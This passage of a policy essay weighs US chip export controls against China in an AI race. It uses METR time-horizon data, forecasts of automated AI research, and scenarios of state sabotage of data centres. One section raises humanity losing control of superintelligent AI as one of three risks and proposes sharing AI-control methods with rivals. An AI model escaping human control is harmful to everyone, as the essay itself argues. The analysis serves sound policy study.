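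AI development has something in common with both cases. A very large training run using methods that already work is a bit like the bomb, since success depends mainly on gathering enough chips, power and engineers. Finding the next method is more like the computer industry. For example, a national project that committed in 2023 to building ever larger models might have been slow to notice the value of training models to reason step by step, which OpenAI demonstrated in 2024. The Soviet case is a warning for China in particular, because a Chinese project that relied on distilling American models could produce good ones cheaply but would have to wait for each new American model before it could make its own.

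These differences suggest centralising what changes slowly, such as electricity, data centres and basic training, and leaving the choice of methods to competing teams. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the atomic bomb project were the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. China's government also builds power stations and data centres while its laboratories compete to develop models. The US government has done almost the reverse, leaving companies to wait years for grid connections while it decides who may use their finished models.

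## How long the lead has to last

The benefits of restricting access to AI tend to arrive before the harms. A ban on renting chips can slow Chinese laboratories within months, while lost students, wary allies and new Chinese chip factories weaken the American lead over years. A policy that makes sense if the competition is settled in the next two years can therefore be a mistake if the competition lasts until 2040.

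Suppose a restriction immediately adds six months to the American lead, about what DeepSeek's researchers expected from a complete end to distillation if the gap starts at three months. Suppose also that the side effects then shorten the lead by two months a year, an invented figure. If the decisive moment comes after one year, the United States is four months further ahead than it would have been without the restriction. If it comes after ten years, the United States is 14 months worse off. Lifting the restriction after three years would avoid that loss only if the side effects stopped too, and China would keep any factories it had built in the meantime.

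### A sudden lead or a gradual one

According to Rhodium Group, this question of timing underlies the whole dispute over chip controls. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect it to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Huang and others see it as another step in the ordinary development of AI, with gradual effects.

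How long the lead has to last depends a lot on how far AI can improve without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes a fast scenario, which he considers unlikely, where AI systems find ways to get more from the same chips, become better AI researchers as a result, and repeat the cycle, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months.

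In a simple model, better methods double what a laboratory's chips can do, so it can run twice as many AI researchers on them. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research in the same time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes four months, the second takes three and the third just over two. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 15 months.

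But the AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. If doubling their number speeds up research by only 30% and makes the next doubling 50% harder, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before (1.5 divided by 1.3), and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if each doubling speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next.

Suppose a rival follows the same path seven months behind. In the accelerating case, the leader's methods are four times as efficient as the rival's after seven months and 32 times as efficient after 14. In the slowing case, the ratio falls from about 3 to 2.5 over the same period. The lead is seven months in both cases, but it becomes more valuable only in the accelerating one. Even then, the rival could cancel much of the lead by stealing or distilling the leader's work.

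If progress is gradual, a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Suppose American AI saves a quarter more time on each task than Chinese AI, but Chinese companies use AI for twice as many tasks. In economies of equal size, China would save 60% more time overall. Restricting China's access to chips would still hurt it, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. But the United States would have less reason to give up foreign customers to keep its best models a few months ahead.

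### What a seven-month lead is worth

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

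Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can handle doubles 1.9 times in seven months, a nearly fourfold increase. If the leader's model can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower's can handle tasks of about seven hours. The present gap of three to four months equals about one doubling. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a seven-month lead would mean a fifteenfold difference in task length.

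The doubling time is the most reliable part of this calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

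A fourfold difference in task length also doesn't mean one model is four times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

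METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

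AI agents may also be less reliable than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected task length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Some of the laboratories' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

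The step from better models to power over another country is larger still. Supporters of a race want what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is one large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents. China is much stronger than those opponents were, and has nuclear weapons. A model that can do four times as much software work unaided might help the United States find flaws in Chinese networks, but it would not by itself disarm China.

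### How much research AI already does

Leading laboratories now use AI for a large share of their research, though they measure it differently. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI runs its agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher works. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts running time, whether or not the agents discover anything.

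OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of the time at complex programming for running models. This is compatible with Naam's figure of 12 minutes, because an agent can be reliable on very short tasks and still finish nearly half of much longer ones. A 46% success rate is already useful to a laboratory that can easily check the results and discard the failures.

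The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR's three-month investigation inside Anthropic. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central conclusion.

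If American laboratories had doubled their pace while Chinese ones kept to their old pace, the American lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old pace. The gap between released models has not grown like that. Chinese laboratories may be speeding up too, by using their own AI agents or distilling better American models. The lead may also be growing where outsiders cannot see it, since Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

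### When forecasters expect the change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is among those who expect very powerful AI soonest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

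Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Minimal AGI is a much lower bar than Christiano's, so the two forecasts are compatible. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosive improvement before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

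These forecasts can change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's success in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well. Both reward persistence and combining ideas from different fields, and researchers can test whether a new training method works.

Critics answer that somebody first has to choose what to measure. A laboratory that picks a bad measure may get a model that scores well but is no more useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters a new video game. He also describes a study he helped run, which found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training since 2019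 than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and AI-written text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This makes it more plausible that initial training can be automated. It is less certain that automation extends to choosing new research directions, since models did poorly at designing tests for METR.

No forecast in this range justifies planning for only one date. Erdil's figures imply a four-in-five chance that the drawbacks of restriction will have years to build up, while Kokotajlo's imply that they will probably come too late to matter.

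### Why chips could matter more than researchers

Educating a human researcher takes decades, but a laboratory with spare chips can start another copy of an AI researcher in minutes. If AI does most of the research, a country's research workforce grows with its stock of chips. With seven times China's compute and models of equal quality, the United States could run seven times as many AI researchers, or give each one seven times as much compute for experiments. China's growing supply of AI graduates would then be a much smaller advantage.

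How much the United States loses by keeping out foreign students also depends on when AI research is automated. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision. If OpenAI meets it and others soon do the same, the student's absence may make little difference to an American laboratory. If full automation comes in 2040, the laboratory loses eight years of work from someone who might have become one of its best researchers.

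Senior researchers may become more valuable as AI research is automated, and less valuable only once automation is nearly complete. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and each of them now directs many agents. A nationality rule that barred a tenth of a laboratory's researchers from its newest model would therefore do the most damage just before full automation, when a few people decide how to use a great deal of compute.

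AI compute is already concentrating without a national project. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the AI compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Experiments could slow an automated laboratory even if its ideas were excellent. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so the laboratory would have to run large tests. A training run that needs thousands of chips for weeks would still need them if an AI designed it. Factories and electricity would take even longer to provide. AI might design a better chip in days, but TSMC would need years to build a new factory for it, and new data centres would still have to wait for electricity. Robots, weapons and power stations face similar delays, so some sceptics doubt that even brilliant AI would quickly change the balance of power.

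These delays affect which controls are worth having. If self-improvement takes off in 2027 or 2028, each country will have to rely mostly on the chips it already has or can rent, so limits on smuggling and remote access matter most. Controls on lithography machines act more slowly and would have little time to work. If progress is gradual, lithography controls become far more important, because the compute gap that Rhodium Group estimates for 2030 depends largely on Chinese chip production.

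### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

A country about to gain a decisive advantage also has to expect its rival to react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn of a Chinese cyberattack as part of a wider argument that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

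*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it does, it can dominate them, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger. A rival would therefore rather stop the project than wait for the outcome. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. To keep the stand-off stable, the paper advises governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities.

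If rivals could reliably deter a bid for dominance, export controls might keep the United States ahead in ordinary competition, but no restriction would let it turn that lead into dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses many of the reasons to doubt that deterrence would work so well. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. A laboratory whose models had begun to improve themselves might look from outside much like one serving more customers, so a rival might not know when to act.

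Sabotage might also fail. A laboratory can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and move work to other data centres, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. The threat of sabotage encourages governments to hide and protect their projects, which makes the projects harder to monitor. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless, especially while many officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They accept that this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

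A rough calculation shows how much Beijing's decision to attack could depend on its officials' beliefs about the American lead. Suppose Beijing considers American domination half as bad as nuclear war, and thinks an attack on American data centres has a 10% chance of starting one. If the attack was sure to succeed, Beijing would gain from it if the chance that the United States was about to dominate was above 20%. If the attack had an even chance of success, the threshold would be 40%. An official who shared Kokotajlo's expectations might therefore favour an attack that one who shared Erdil's would reject. American leaders who describe their lead as decisive could make sabotage more likely, even if they are wrong.

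### The triple risk of a race

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose, it could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. The dangers are connected. A close race would leave the United States and its rival less time to make their systems safe and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety. Fear of losing would also push governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, before they understood the systems well.

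Aschenbrenner proposes getting far enough ahead to use part of the lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept its terms, or that the United States could overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that American leaders would choose to use the lead for safety. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

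Their argument works best against an open bid for dominance. It is weaker against Amodei's plan to combine chip controls with a slower pace, because slowing down would give American companies time for safety work that they would lose in a race. China might still see the controls as an attempt to dominate it, no matter how the United States used the extra time.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country is fully committed to a race. They cite the lack of strict secrecy, China's public statements and Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls. Washington tightened those controls sharply a month later, which weakens the last piece of evidence. The tightening also gives Beijing a reason to wonder whether the United States has begun to race, though it does not show that China has done so.

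Their main practical proposal is for governments to share methods of keeping AI under control, even with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese laboratory that loses control of its AI. Sharing would be harder than it was with nuclear locks, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. To share safety methods, a government could not restrict all its AI research. It would have to decide which results to keep secret and which to give its rival.
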